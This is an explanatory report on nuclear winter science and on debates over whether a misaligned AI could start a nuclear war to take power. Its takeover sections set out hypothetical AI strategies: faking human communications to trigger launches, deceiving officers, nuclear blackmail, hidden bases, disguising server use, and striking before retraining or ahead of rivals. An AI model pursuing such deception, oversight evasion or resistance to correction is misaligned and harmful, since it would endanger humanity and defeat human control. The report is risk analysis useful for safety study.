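# Nuclear War Started by a Misaligned AI: Climate Damage and Comparison with Human Nuclear Risk

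## Nuclear winter, nuclear autumn and misaligned AI: the background

Nuclear winter is severe global cooling, lasting years, that soot from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Nuclear autumn is weaker or shorter cooling that still damages harvests. Scientists have disagreed about the size of the effect since 1983, nearly always assuming that governments start the war. A newer concern is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system with goals its developers never intended might deliberately cause such a war to take power from people. Some people think such a system could use nuclear war to gain power, others think nuclear weapons would not let it end humanity, and others think human decisions remain the main danger whatever AI does.

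### The weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. They held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Some 4,012, a third of the total, were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200, or 17 to 18 per cent of the total, were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

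Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that the Federation of American Scientists has since brought up to 2026, divide the same total by country:

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
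| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

(India's 12 is a subtraction. The tally lists no deployed Indian warheads but places only 178 of the 190 in reserve, and the world total comes out right only if the other 12 are deployed.)

These are estimates, and the evidence behind them is getting thinner because New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their strategic deployments, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. The world total has fallen far below its 1986 peak of about 70,300 warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues point out that it now falls only because the two countries are dismantling retired warheads, while the stockpiles available for use are growing again.

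It is harder to establish how far AI is used in nuclear command and control (the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which states authorise and use these weapons). Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI already contributes to many such systems. The working assumption is that it is used for support tasks, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and monitoring forces, but not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. This is unconfirmed because every nuclear state keeps these systems secret.

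### How burning cities could cool the planet

The cooling would come mainly from fire. A warhead that explodes over a city ignites flammable material around it, and burning wood, plastics, asphalt and fuel give off smoke rich in black carbon, or soot. Where there is plenty to burn and little wind, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire whose rising heat draws in wind from all sides and can lift smoke very high. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere but removes hardly any from the stratosphere, the dry layer that begins roughly where airliners cruise. Sunlight warms the dark particles, which may make them rise further. Soot in the stratosphere spreads around the globe and can stay for years. *Nuclear winter*, a 1988 paper on the science and politics of the idea, describes how the soot absorbs incoming sunlight but lets the ground's infrared heat escape to space. The surface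 therefore cools, most of all in the interiors of continents.

Nobody can test this chain as a whole. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, breaks it into stages: the war scenario, the fuel and fire, the smoke, the lofting, and the circulation around the globe. Each stage depends on the one before, so an error in estimating how much of a city burns carries through to the estimated temperature. The altitude the smoke reaches is among the assumptions that vary most between studies. Modellers measure soot in teragrams (Tg, millions of tonnes), and the current debate is largely about how many teragrams a given war would put into the stratosphere.

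### Where "winter" and "autumn" come from

Before 1982 most experts considered climate effects a minor problem compared with the other horrors of a nuclear war. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel compared the dust and smoke from such a war with those of a large volcanic eruption. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), a history of the episode, the atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen read the panel's report and worried that it had concentrated on dust and neglected smoke from burning forests and industrial centres. In 1982 he and John Birks published a paper on that smoke, but they did not try to calculate how far temperatures would fall.

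Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan modelled the climate effects of nuclear war in a 1983 *Science* paper known as TTAPS, after their initials. Several of them had previously worked on Martian dust storms or on the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs. Their baseline case was a 5,000-megaton war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the model, land temperatures dropped to about minus 20°C a month after the war and stayed below normal for some 300 days. Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*, a news report from the time, credits Turco with coining "nuclear winter".

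The model was crude and one-dimensional, treating the atmosphere as a single vertical column of air with no winds to carry heat in from the oceans. According to Scouras and colleagues, critics also objected that it ignored feedbacks and poorly represented how rain removes smoke. Politics made the argument worse. According to the American Institute of Physics history, the scientists announced their results explicitly to promote arms control, and the critics who attacked the model's weaknesses were mostly opponents of disarmament. Sagan even proposed a threshold, somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads worldwide, below which a war could not cause nuclear winter. Today's deployed warheads alone number twice the upper figure, though a threshold based on 1983 models deserves little weight now.

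Better models soon gave milder results. In June 1986, *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that an apocalyptic winter was unlikely. Thompson and Schneider instead expected a ruinous "nuclear fall", according to the American Institute of Physics history. Writers have since associated the article with "nuclear autumn", the equivalent phrase outside North America.

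The origin of "nuclear autumn" is less certain than that of "nuclear winter", which is credited to Turco. The wording was in general circulation by the end of 1986. A transcript from Retro Report, which makes documentaries about old news stories, includes a CBS broadcast of 12 December 1986 that described life after nuclear war as "nuclear fall, severe, but survivable" and included an interview with Starley Thompson. Thompson and Schneider made the idea respectable, but it is doubtful whether they also coined the term.

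The term "nuclear autumn" softened the description of the damage without retracting the forecast. The same forecast could be called survivable or ruinous, since a summer as cold as autumn kills crops. The TTAPS group also kept using the term "nuclear winter". *Climate and Smoke*, the group's own 1990 reappraisal, reported three-dimensional simulations of the most likely soot injections from a full-scale war. In the simulations, midsummer land temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes fell by 10 to 20°C on average, with drops of up to 35°C in places.

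The meaning of "winter" has also changed. TTAPS described a cold that lasted months, and models from 2007 onwards extended it to years. Some authors now use the word for almost any cooling after a nuclear war, so a headline about "nuclear winter" may refer to a fall of one degree or of eight. Scouras and colleagues use it this way for brevity, but concede that it properly refers to a large drop in temperature.

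### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment concerns the system's goals rather than how well it works. A warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for a missile has malfunctioned, but it is not misaligned. A system that correctly recognises the birds and reports a missile anyway, because a false alarm serves a goal it has acquired, is misaligned. Saying that a system has a "goal" or "wants" something here means that it reliably picks actions that lead towards some outcome, and does not imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

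Such goals could arise because developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, rather than writing its aims into it directly. The training may instil an aim that looks like the intended one for as long as the developers are checking. For example, a system rewarded for reports that reviewers approve of may learn to aim for accuracy, or it may learn to aim for approval. The two are usually hard to tell apart, but a system that aims only for approval has no reason to correct an error that reviewers would never notice.

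In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. This could happen without anyone being killed, and even a takeover that killed a great many people would not be extinction, which means the death of every human.

The usual argument for why an AI system would seek power, known as instrumental convergence, starts from the observation that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. For example, a system that aims to maximise a company's share price twenty years from now and one that aims to prove as many theorems as possible would both do better with more computing hardware and money. Both would do worse if somebody switched them off next week or retrained them to pursue a different goal. People control the hardware and the money, and they can switch the systems off or retrain them. Reducing people's control would therefore be useful to a sufficiently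 capable system with either goal, even if it had no hostility towards them.

Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about the limits of this argument. It applies to goals that reach far into the future and are never quite complete; a system that aims only to finish a translation by Friday would gain almost nothing from taking over the world. It also assumes that the system can make and carry out long plans. It leaves out the fact that people would probably shut down a system that attempted a takeover and failed, so the system might achieve more of its goal by cooperating. Developers may also succeed in training systems to keep within firm limits when pursuing a goal. The argument shows that power would be useful to a wide range of possible AI systems, but not how many real systems would seek it.

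### Four ways a nuclear war could begin

Discussion of "AI and nuclear war" regularly runs together four different events:

- People start a war without AI. They may mean to, or they may escalate step by step from a smaller conflict, or they may respond to a false alarm.
- People start a war on bad AI advice. The system is wrong, or it leaves out options that a human adviser would have raised, and the leader relies on it.
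- People deliberately use AI to attack. A government might, for instance, send autonomous weapons against an enemy's nuclear sites and draw nuclear retaliation.
- A misaligned AI starts a war for its own ends, either by acting directly or by deceiving the people who can order a launch.

This report is about the last of these, AI-initiated nuclear war. The natural comparison is human-initiated nuclear war, with or without a bad adviser, because that danger exists even if no AI system ever turns against its makers.

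Much of the published evidence bears on the comparison between misaligned AI and human nuclear risk. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports a King's College London study in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated international crises. That is a reason not to take a language model's advice in a crisis or put one in charge, but it is very little evidence about misalignment, since the models were playing through crises that the researchers had set them. The Arms Control Association editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) also focuses on human leaders. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement, and of AI-enabled warfare that leaves commanders less time to think. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window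 for verifying an incoming strike and weighing a response at only roughly 15 to 30 minutes.

Officers in a command post who see a false warning on a screen cannot easily tell whether the software has made an error or is deliberately deceiving them. Errors occur at random times, and engineers can find and fix them. A capable system that intended to deceive could instead perform reliably until the worst moment, such as the middle of a real crisis.

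The distinction also affects the main safeguard that governments have discussed, keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person must make any decision to use a nuclear weapon. If the rule holds, it stops a machine from launching on its own authority. It offers much less protection when the person deciding has false information. The Arms Control Association calls the principle necessary but insufficient even when no AI has aims of its own.

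### What the answer depends on

A misaligned AI that could neither reach nuclear weapons nor deceive the people who control them would pose no nuclear danger, however hostile its goals. Its motive also matters. An AI trying to seize power would have a reason not to burn cities, because they contain the power supplies, factories and technicians that keep AI systems running.

The severity of the climate damage matters partly because it affects a misaligned AI's motive for starting a nuclear war. Cold and famine would weaken people far more than data centres, so a deep nuclear winter would make war a more effective weapon against humanity than a mild nuclear autumn would. Climate models also do not cover what the AI might do after the war. When people fight a nuclear war, survivors on both sides have reasons to stop and rebuild, but an AI that started one to take power might continue to act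 against the survivors.

The comparison also depends on probability, because a worse war can deserve less worry if it is sufficiently less likely. No two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, and no AI has ever started a war, so nobody can settle the comparison by counting past cases.

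## The case that a misaligned AI could use nuclear war to take power

The nuclear states have thousands of weapons that could wreck the most powerful governments within hours. A misaligned AI that wanted to take power could try to get these weapons used instead of inventing comparable ones. The most direct statement of this view is a 2025 forum comment, and the discussion around it includes many of the arguments for and against.

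### Nuclear arsenals as a ready-made means of takeover

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 Redwood Research post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many people would die in an AI takeover. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, replied that the takeover itself would probably kill more people than Greenblatt thought. The commenter was apparently Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, since the comment refers to *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* as its writer's own work.

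Herd called the nuclear arsenals an "excellent takeover mechanism" and argued that they are deadlier to humans than to AI systems. An AI that set off a nuclear exchange could rebuild even if the world economy collapsed, as long as it had enough working robots, power sources and factories. Herd assumed that an AI could start the exchange, most easily by faking human communications.

He acknowledged that the plan depends on how far robotics has advanced by then, though he guessed that clumsy robots would be enough if they could build better ones. He also admitted that he knew little about electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. He concluded only that there is a "nontrivial chance" that triggering a nuclear exchange would be the easiest or fastest route to takeover.

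In reply, Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than 25 per cent of people. He thought the explosions and their immediate effects would probably kill fewer than a billion, and he saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. A quarter of the world's population is about two billion people, so cold and hunger could kill as many as the attack itself without the total exceeding his upper figure. He added that the winter would arrive while AI was rapidly transforming the economy, and that the effect of this on the number of deaths was unclear.

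Herd partly conceded, saying that he was "probably way off" and that his information came from a 2017 conversation. He reported that a GPT-5 model's answer roughly matched Greenblatt's estimate. He also accepted that technology developed by AI might prevent many of the famine deaths if whoever controlled it chose to help. But a chatbot's answer is weak evidence, and neither man cited a climate or famine study, so the exchange does not establish how many people would die.

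The concession also leaves most of Herd's argument intact, because the death toll is a poor measure of how useful a war would be to an AI. To take power, an AI has to stop people from resisting it, switching it off or building a rival. A war that killed a tenth of humanity might achieve that if it destroyed the main governments, armed forces and communications networks. Even killing half of humanity would be no use to an AI if its own servers lost power. Greenblatt asked elsewhere in the thread whether killing 90 per cent of people instead of 30 per cent would improve an AI's chances at all.

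### Why weaker systems have more reason to kill

Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to be more likely to kill people, though his argument concerns killing in general rather than nuclear war. In his view, a less powerful AI would find it harder to be confident of winning without killing more people. An AI that had seized only part of the world's power might also kill to keep that power, because people would still be a threat to it.

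In a comment under Nate Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, a user who appears to be the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources on security. A civilisation that strong would gain almost nothing from a nuclear war. A weak AI system could not guard against billions of people in this way, so killing most of them might be its easiest way to win.

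Another participant in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would face missile attacks, sabotage and competing AI systems. Killing most people early would remove these dangers and make the rest of its plan easier to predict. But the participant had an engineered virus in mind, and Greenblatt's example of mass killing is also a pandemic. A pandemic would leave buildings, power lines and factories standing, so the argument for killing people early does not by itself favour nuclear war.

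Soares supplied a motive that fits nuclear war better. People who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another that might threaten the first. A commenter replied that the first AI could destroy humanity's technology and leave the people alive, since eight billion people without modern infrastructure would not produce a rival soon. Nuclear weapons are much better suited to destroying technology than to killing everyone. Advanced AI requires large data centres and a small number of highly specialised factories, and a major war could destroy many of them. That could also harm the attacking AI, because its own hardware comes from the same factories.

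The history of coups offers some evidence that an AI seizing power would avoid mass killing. Greenblatt argued that coups are surprisingly bloodless, often because avoiding bloodshed is the plotters' best strategy, and he expected the same to hold for AI. Others in the thread objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and fear foreign sanctions, while an AI may not care about either. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need very few citizens, but he accepted that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a human plotter. The analogy therefore depends on the AI still needing people for something.

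### How rival AI systems could reward haste

Herd's argument is stronger if there are several misaligned AI systems with different goals. A system that waits risks another taking over first, so a fast, risky plan becomes more attractive than a safer one that takes years.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the pressure from rivals would have to be to make an AI start a nuclear war rather than wait. Suppose that the AI has a 15 per cent chance of taking power by starting a war now, and a 60 per cent chance by patient means if no rival moves first. Its overall chance of success by waiting is 60 per cent multiplied by the chance that no rival moves first. This falls below 15 per cent only if the chance of a rival moving first is above 75 per cent. Competition can therefore make war the better option even when it would probably fail, but the competition has to be severe if the patient plan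 is much more likely to work.

An AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it faces a similar choice. If it will soon lose its chance to act, a plan that is unlikely to succeed may serve its goals better than waiting.

Greenblatt pointed out that the number of systems also matters because, even if most misaligned AI systems would gain nothing from mass deaths, one might be in an unusual position where it would. If ten systems each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being in that position, the chance that at least one was would be about 40 per cent. The chance would be lower for real systems because they would be less independent, particularly if they were copies of one model. A system with a motive would also still be far from carrying out a successful attack.

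Christiano thought conflict among AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A few days' head start would matter little to AI systems as a group, but it might give one of them a much larger share of everything. A system in such a contest might grab resources that people need to survive, even if it would have left those resources alone in peacetime.

Rivals might also bargain. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter suggested that several AI systems could agree to divide the gains among themselves and exclude humanity from the negotiations. Another replied that coordination is hard for any competing parties, so there is no obvious reason to expect AI systems to find it easier than people do. If AI systems can bargain successfully, most of the pressure to attack hastily disappears, although people could still lose control.

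Nuclear war is also an awkward weapon against a rival AI, because it would damage power supplies and data centres on all sides. It would help only an AI that expected to survive in better condition than its rivals. An AI with a protected site and a stock of robots might expect that, unlike one that ran in the same commercial data centres as its rivals.

### Threats as an alternative to war

An AI might gain more by threatening to use nuclear weapons than by using them. Christiano suggested that a weak AI could end up killing a lot of people by threatening humans to make them back down and then carrying out the threat.

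Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, describes two ways AI systems might use threats, though he doesn't tie either to nuclear weapons. They might threaten key individuals, such as political leaders or the heads of companies running large numbers of AI systems, to make them cooperate. They might also build a base with enough destructive power that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many relatively small countries today. Nuclear weapons are an obvious way to protect such a base, because states already rely on them to deter attack.

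A threat that works leaves the power grid and the chip factories intact, which is a large advantage over war. But it is harder to arrange than deceiving officers into launching, which only has to work once. To extract concessions, an AI has to show that it can cause a launch and then keep that ability while governments try to remove it. Making the threat also alerts people that something is wrong, so the AI loses the advantage of secrecy.

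The threat must also be believable. If the AI depends on human industry, carrying out the threat would probably destroy the AI, and a government that understood this might refuse to give in. Nuclear-armed states have the same problem, since using their weapons would risk their own destruction, yet other countries still take their threats seriously. Governments might be just as cautious with an AI, especially if they could not tell how much damage it would accept.

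Threats also widen the range of AI systems that might cause a nuclear war to include those that don't see war as the best route to power. A system that would much prefer people to obey it could still start a war if they refused its demands, or if they tried to disarm it and it decided to attack before it lost the ability to.

### What the AI would destroy along with its enemies

The main objection is that the AI would be attacking the economy that keeps it running. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, develops this objection in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which means AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The post responds to a scenario from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which everyone on Earth falls dead within the same second. AI Impacts argues that the AI would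 probably be dooming itself too:

1. AI systems need electricity from a grid. People operate the power plants, repair them and manufacture the spare parts.
2. The specialised chips that run AI, known as GPUs, last about five to seven years, and then somebody has to replace them.
3. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each stage has only a few key companies, in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.
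4. An AI that killed these people would destroy the system that sustains it unless it could already do all of their work.
5. It could not be confident of doing their work without testing itself first. People would notice an AI practising chip manufacture or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice that it was lying about its goals.

Nuclear war would be better for the AI than Yudkowsky's scenario in some ways and worse in others. Billions of people would probably survive the explosions, including many engineers and power workers, so the necessary skills would not disappear immediately. But a war would destroy equipment as well as people. Blast and fire would wreck industrial areas, and electromagnetic pulse could disable power grids and electronics far from any explosion. Famine would then reduce and scatter the surviving workforce, leaving fewer technicians to keep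 data centres running.

The cold and dimmed sunlight could last for years, perhaps about as long as the AI's existing chips would keep working. The AI might run out of working hardware before farming and trade had recovered enough to support a chip industry. Solar panels would also produce less electricity during those years.

The damage to chip production would depend on which countries fought. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and the machines that print their finest patterns come from the Netherlands. A war between India and Pakistan might leave both industries physically intact. A full-scale war involving the United States and Russia or China probably would not, but such a war would also be the most likely to destroy the governments that would oppose the AI.

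*Lessons from the Cold War*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this dependence could act as a deterrent. A country attacked during the Cold War had to retaliate to make the destruction mutual, but a nuclear war would harm an AI that could not function without human labour even if nobody struck back. The essay suggests preserving the dependence by securing the chip supply chain and perhaps designing data centres that cannot operate without human intervention. This would deter only an AI that cared about its future and could not get around the safeguard.

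### Ways round the dependence

The most important answer is robotics, because an AI needs few people or none once robots can maintain power stations, build factories and make more robots. Herd thought a small surviving base would be enough, since it could build up to a larger one. AI Impacts replies to this kind of argument that a robot with good hands would still lack the skills needed, just as most people have capable hands but cannot make a computer chip.

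A reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it doesn't look for solutions from the AI's point of view and so misses obvious partial ones. The complaint seems fair, since an AI could store spare chips, run fewer copies of itself or use older chips that are easier to manufacture. As the reader noted, the AI would need Earth to remain hospitable to humans for some time, and the question is how long. Each partial solution shortens that time without reducing it to zero.

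An AI might survive the immediate effects of war, including the explosions and the collapse of the grid, in a protected site with its own power supply. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could maintain a huge population in a relatively small space, possibly underground, or divide themselves among many hidden locations. But building a protected site would take money, labour and secrecy, and an AI that had managed it would already have solved one of its biggest problems, the risk of people switching it off.

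The AI might also keep people working by persuading or coercing those with the necessary skills. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible but considers it difficult, because these people are spread around the world and all the relevant ones would need to cooperate. A war might make persuasion easier, since hungry survivors could agree to work for anyone who offered food and electricity, but it would also cut the transport links that a worldwide supply chain depends on.

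Another answer is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible, since murder-suicide exists among humans, but argues that an AI without long-term goals would have much less reason to seek power. An AI indifferent to its own survival could still cause a nuclear war, and it would be harder to deter than one with plans for the future. But it would not be using the war to take power, so this possibility gives little support to Herd's argument.

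Robotics complicates that argument. A large nuclear war would probably destroy the AI along with its enemies unless robots could already replace human workers, and by then the AI would have many other ways to win and much less need for a war. Nuclear war would make the most sense in the period between, when the AI could only just rebuild by itself but could not yet defeat people by other means, or when a rival was about to overtake it. That period might last for years if robots improve slowly, or hardly exist if the same advances that made the AI independent also made it overwhelmingly strong.

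### How much damage would suit an AI

An AI seeking power would have reason to destroy governments' ability to act together and humanity's ability to build a rival system. It would also have reason to preserve electricity supplies, chips and, for a time, the people who maintain them. A limited nuclear war would serve these aims better than one that caused a full nuclear winter. A few weeks of fighting followed by a nuclear autumn might leave states poor, frightened and hostile to one another while much of the world's industry kept working.

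How much an AI would want a more severe nuclear winter depends on how much it still needs people. Famine would give a self-sufficient AI an advantage over humans, but it would threaten the survival of an AI that relied on human technicians. An AI that could already manage alone therefore has the strongest reason to want a severe winter, but it also has the least need for a war.

An AI probably could not control how much damage the war did. Once the first weapons exploded, frightened governments would decide what happened next, and they might escalate a war the AI intended to be small. The effect on the climate would also be uncertain, because nobody has observed modern cities burning after a nuclear attack, and greater intelligence would not supply those observations. An AI that wanted a "nuclear autumn", a milder cooling, might cause a nuclear winter instead, or too little disruption to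 be worth the risk.

A limited war would also leave capable enemies. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a critique of Greenblatt's estimates, Levin argues that humans would fight back against an AI that threatened their survival. He expects a conflict with a misaligned AI to end either with relatively few deaths or with extinction, and rarely in between. If he is right, after a limited war the AI would have to defeat the survivors by other means or face people who had identified it and still had armies. Its best hope would be for the survivors to blame each other, which is more plausible if the war looked like an ordinary war between states.

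Karnofsky suggests that if it became obvious that AI systems were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are concentrated, drastically reducing the number of AI systems running. A nuclear war that failed to disable the major militaries might provoke that response. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also warns against assuming that an AI is certain to succeed at any task, however difficult. It predicts that states would harden their arsenals further if advanced AI seemed about to neutralise them.

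### Quieter routes to power

An AI that could wait would probably have better options. Karnofsky's essay assumes AI systems about as capable as skilled people, not superintelligence. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Google, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

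These copies could earn money, recruit human allies and rent property under those allies' names. They could make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work while using them for something else. As businesses and armed forces adopted AI, people would give AI systems control of robots, vehicles and weapons. The AI systems would mostly behave well in the meantime, for the same reason that a population planning a revolt avoids isolated uprisings. Karnofsky includes advanced weapons in the later stages of this process, so it might end violently, but the AI systems would already be strong and would choose when the violence began.

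Christiano described a similar danger in an interview reported by Fortune (2023). He thought civilisation could be at risk once society could no longer function without AI, because people would then be vulnerable if a powerful system stopped acting in their interest. He did not think a sudden AI attack was the most likely way for people to die. On this view, people would eventually need AI more than AI needed them, so an AI that expected this would have a strong reason to wait.

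Greenblatt makes the comparison most clearly, using *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems gradually gain control of the economy and the military. He argues that by the end of the scenario, killing large numbers of people made almost no difference to the AI's prospects. At every earlier point, mass killing would have increased the uncertainty and might have provoked a stronger human response, while the AI could keep accumulating power without it. Redwood Research's post adds that an AI may want human allies during a transitional period, so sparing people might benefit it.

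This is a strong argument against nuclear war as the usual route to takeover, but it assumes that the AI has time, meaning that it can remain undetected, its developers will not replace it with a system that has other goals, and no rival will act first. A misaligned AI without these advantages might still gamble on nuclear war, so the case for nuclear war applies mainly to desperate or hurried systems.

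### How many people might die in a takeover

Greenblatt's figures all assume that an AI takeover has happened. They cover deaths from three causes. The largest is industrial expansion after the takeover, when AI systems with complete control might make Earth uninhabitable by building factories and power plants on an enormous scale. AI systems might also actively want people dead. The remaining cause is the takeover itself, which would include any nuclear war.

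| Cause of death, given takeover | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| AI systems that actively want people dead | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion has not caused extinction | No figure | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | No figure | 25% | 50% |

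An expected share is an average over possible outcomes, so an expected 25 per cent could mean that a quarter of humanity dies in every takeover, or that everyone dies in a quarter of takeovers and nobody dies in the rest. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. The overall figure combines a 25 per cent chance of extinction with about 35 per cent of people dying in the other 75 per cent of cases, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points.

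His definitions also affect the numbers. He counts a takeover as causing extinction only if it kills everyone within 300 years. His definition of "death" includes changing people so drastically without their consent that they effectively become someone else, and making digital copies of them against their will, if they would still object after reflection.

Greenblatt described the post as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic and said that moderate changes in the estimates should not alter what most people do. He has revised his estimates both down and up. In the 2023 discussion under Soares's post, he first put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, then lowered it to about 20 per cent. In the comments on the 2025 post, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from around 25 to perhaps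 35 per cent. One reader doubted that anyone knows enough to put numbers on the question. Greenblatt's estimates are best read as one careful person's opinion, because he has no data that could show whether 50 per cent is closer to the truth than 20 or 80.

Greenblatt does not divide the 25 per cent for the takeover itself among pandemics, nuclear war and other methods. If one in five takeovers involved a nuclear war that killed a quarter of humanity, nuclear war would account for five of those 25 percentage points. Herd has conceded the point about the death toll, so his case for a higher total depends on how often an AI would choose nuclear war and what it would do to the survivors afterwards.

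## The case that nuclear weapons would not let an AI end humanity

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that an AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it controlled every warhead in the world. Their conclusion is only about extinction, so it doesn't contradict Herd's argument that an AI might use a nuclear war to gain power.

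Michael Vermeer, the report's lead author, explained its reasoning for general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). A news article in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), quotes many of the report's findings. Despite the article's headline, the researchers analysed scenarios and did not play a wargame.

### How the researchers tested the idea

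The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by looking for at least one convincing scenario in which an AI might kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate.

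Vermeer's team counted only the death of every human. Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us". The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try. If no method could work, the AI's motives would not matter. Setting motives aside also makes the problem more manageable, because analysts can count warheads without knowing the goals of a system that nobody has built yet.

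Vermeer offered this approach as an alternative to forecasting. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, and his team doubted that such numbers help policymakers. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares says the most likely outcome of advanced AI is that literally everyone dies. Another critic, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, replies that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could refute them.

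RAND's hypothesis is falsifiable, but a failure to refute it does not prove it. The three researchers reported that they "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that no such way exists, but it is weaker evidence if the AI is much better than they are at finding one.

The "existing constraints" include the safeguards on launching nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that RAND concluded AI could not "at present" cause nuclear use because of those safeguards, but that this could change. Vermeer's article relies on a more durable argument, because it assumes that the safeguards have already failed and that the AI can launch every nuclear weapon.

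### Why some people would probably survive

Only a third of warheads are deployed, so assuming that an AI could launch all of them overstates what it could do. Vermeer considers three ways the weapons could kill people.

Nuclear explosions could not reach everyone, because people live in too many places. Radioactive fallout could kill people far from any explosion and contaminate their food, but there are not enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Any warhead used to set fire to a city would also be unavailable to contaminate a distant farming region.

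Nuclear winter is the most serious possibility because cold and darkness would reach people who were not targeted. Vermeer argues that even attacks on the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. He concludes that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter together would "most likely" not cause human extinction.

Human extinction would be very hard to cause. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually restore the species. If the minimum were 4,000, an attack would have to leave fewer than one survivor for every two million people alive today. A famine that killed 99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 80 million. The distribution of survivors also matters, because 4,000 people in isolated groups of twenty might die out even if a single community of that size would not. But a war that left millions alive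 would almost certainly leave some groups large enough to continue.

*Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the same conclusion independently of RAND. In the comments, its author accepted that the risk could be significantly worse if states built more or different weapons, or combined them with other weapons of mass destruction. The author thought arsenals could return to Cold War levels of more than 70,000 weapons, and promised to clarify that the post was about present risks. RAND's argument has the same limitation, because it depends on the size of today's arsenals.

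The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* is more pessimistic. It predicts that famine would kill "most humans and large animals" after a war fought with American or Russian strategic weapons. But "most" could mean 90 per cent, which would leave about 800 million people alive. The page gives a strong reason to fear nuclear winter, but its prediction falls short of the human extinction mentioned in its title.

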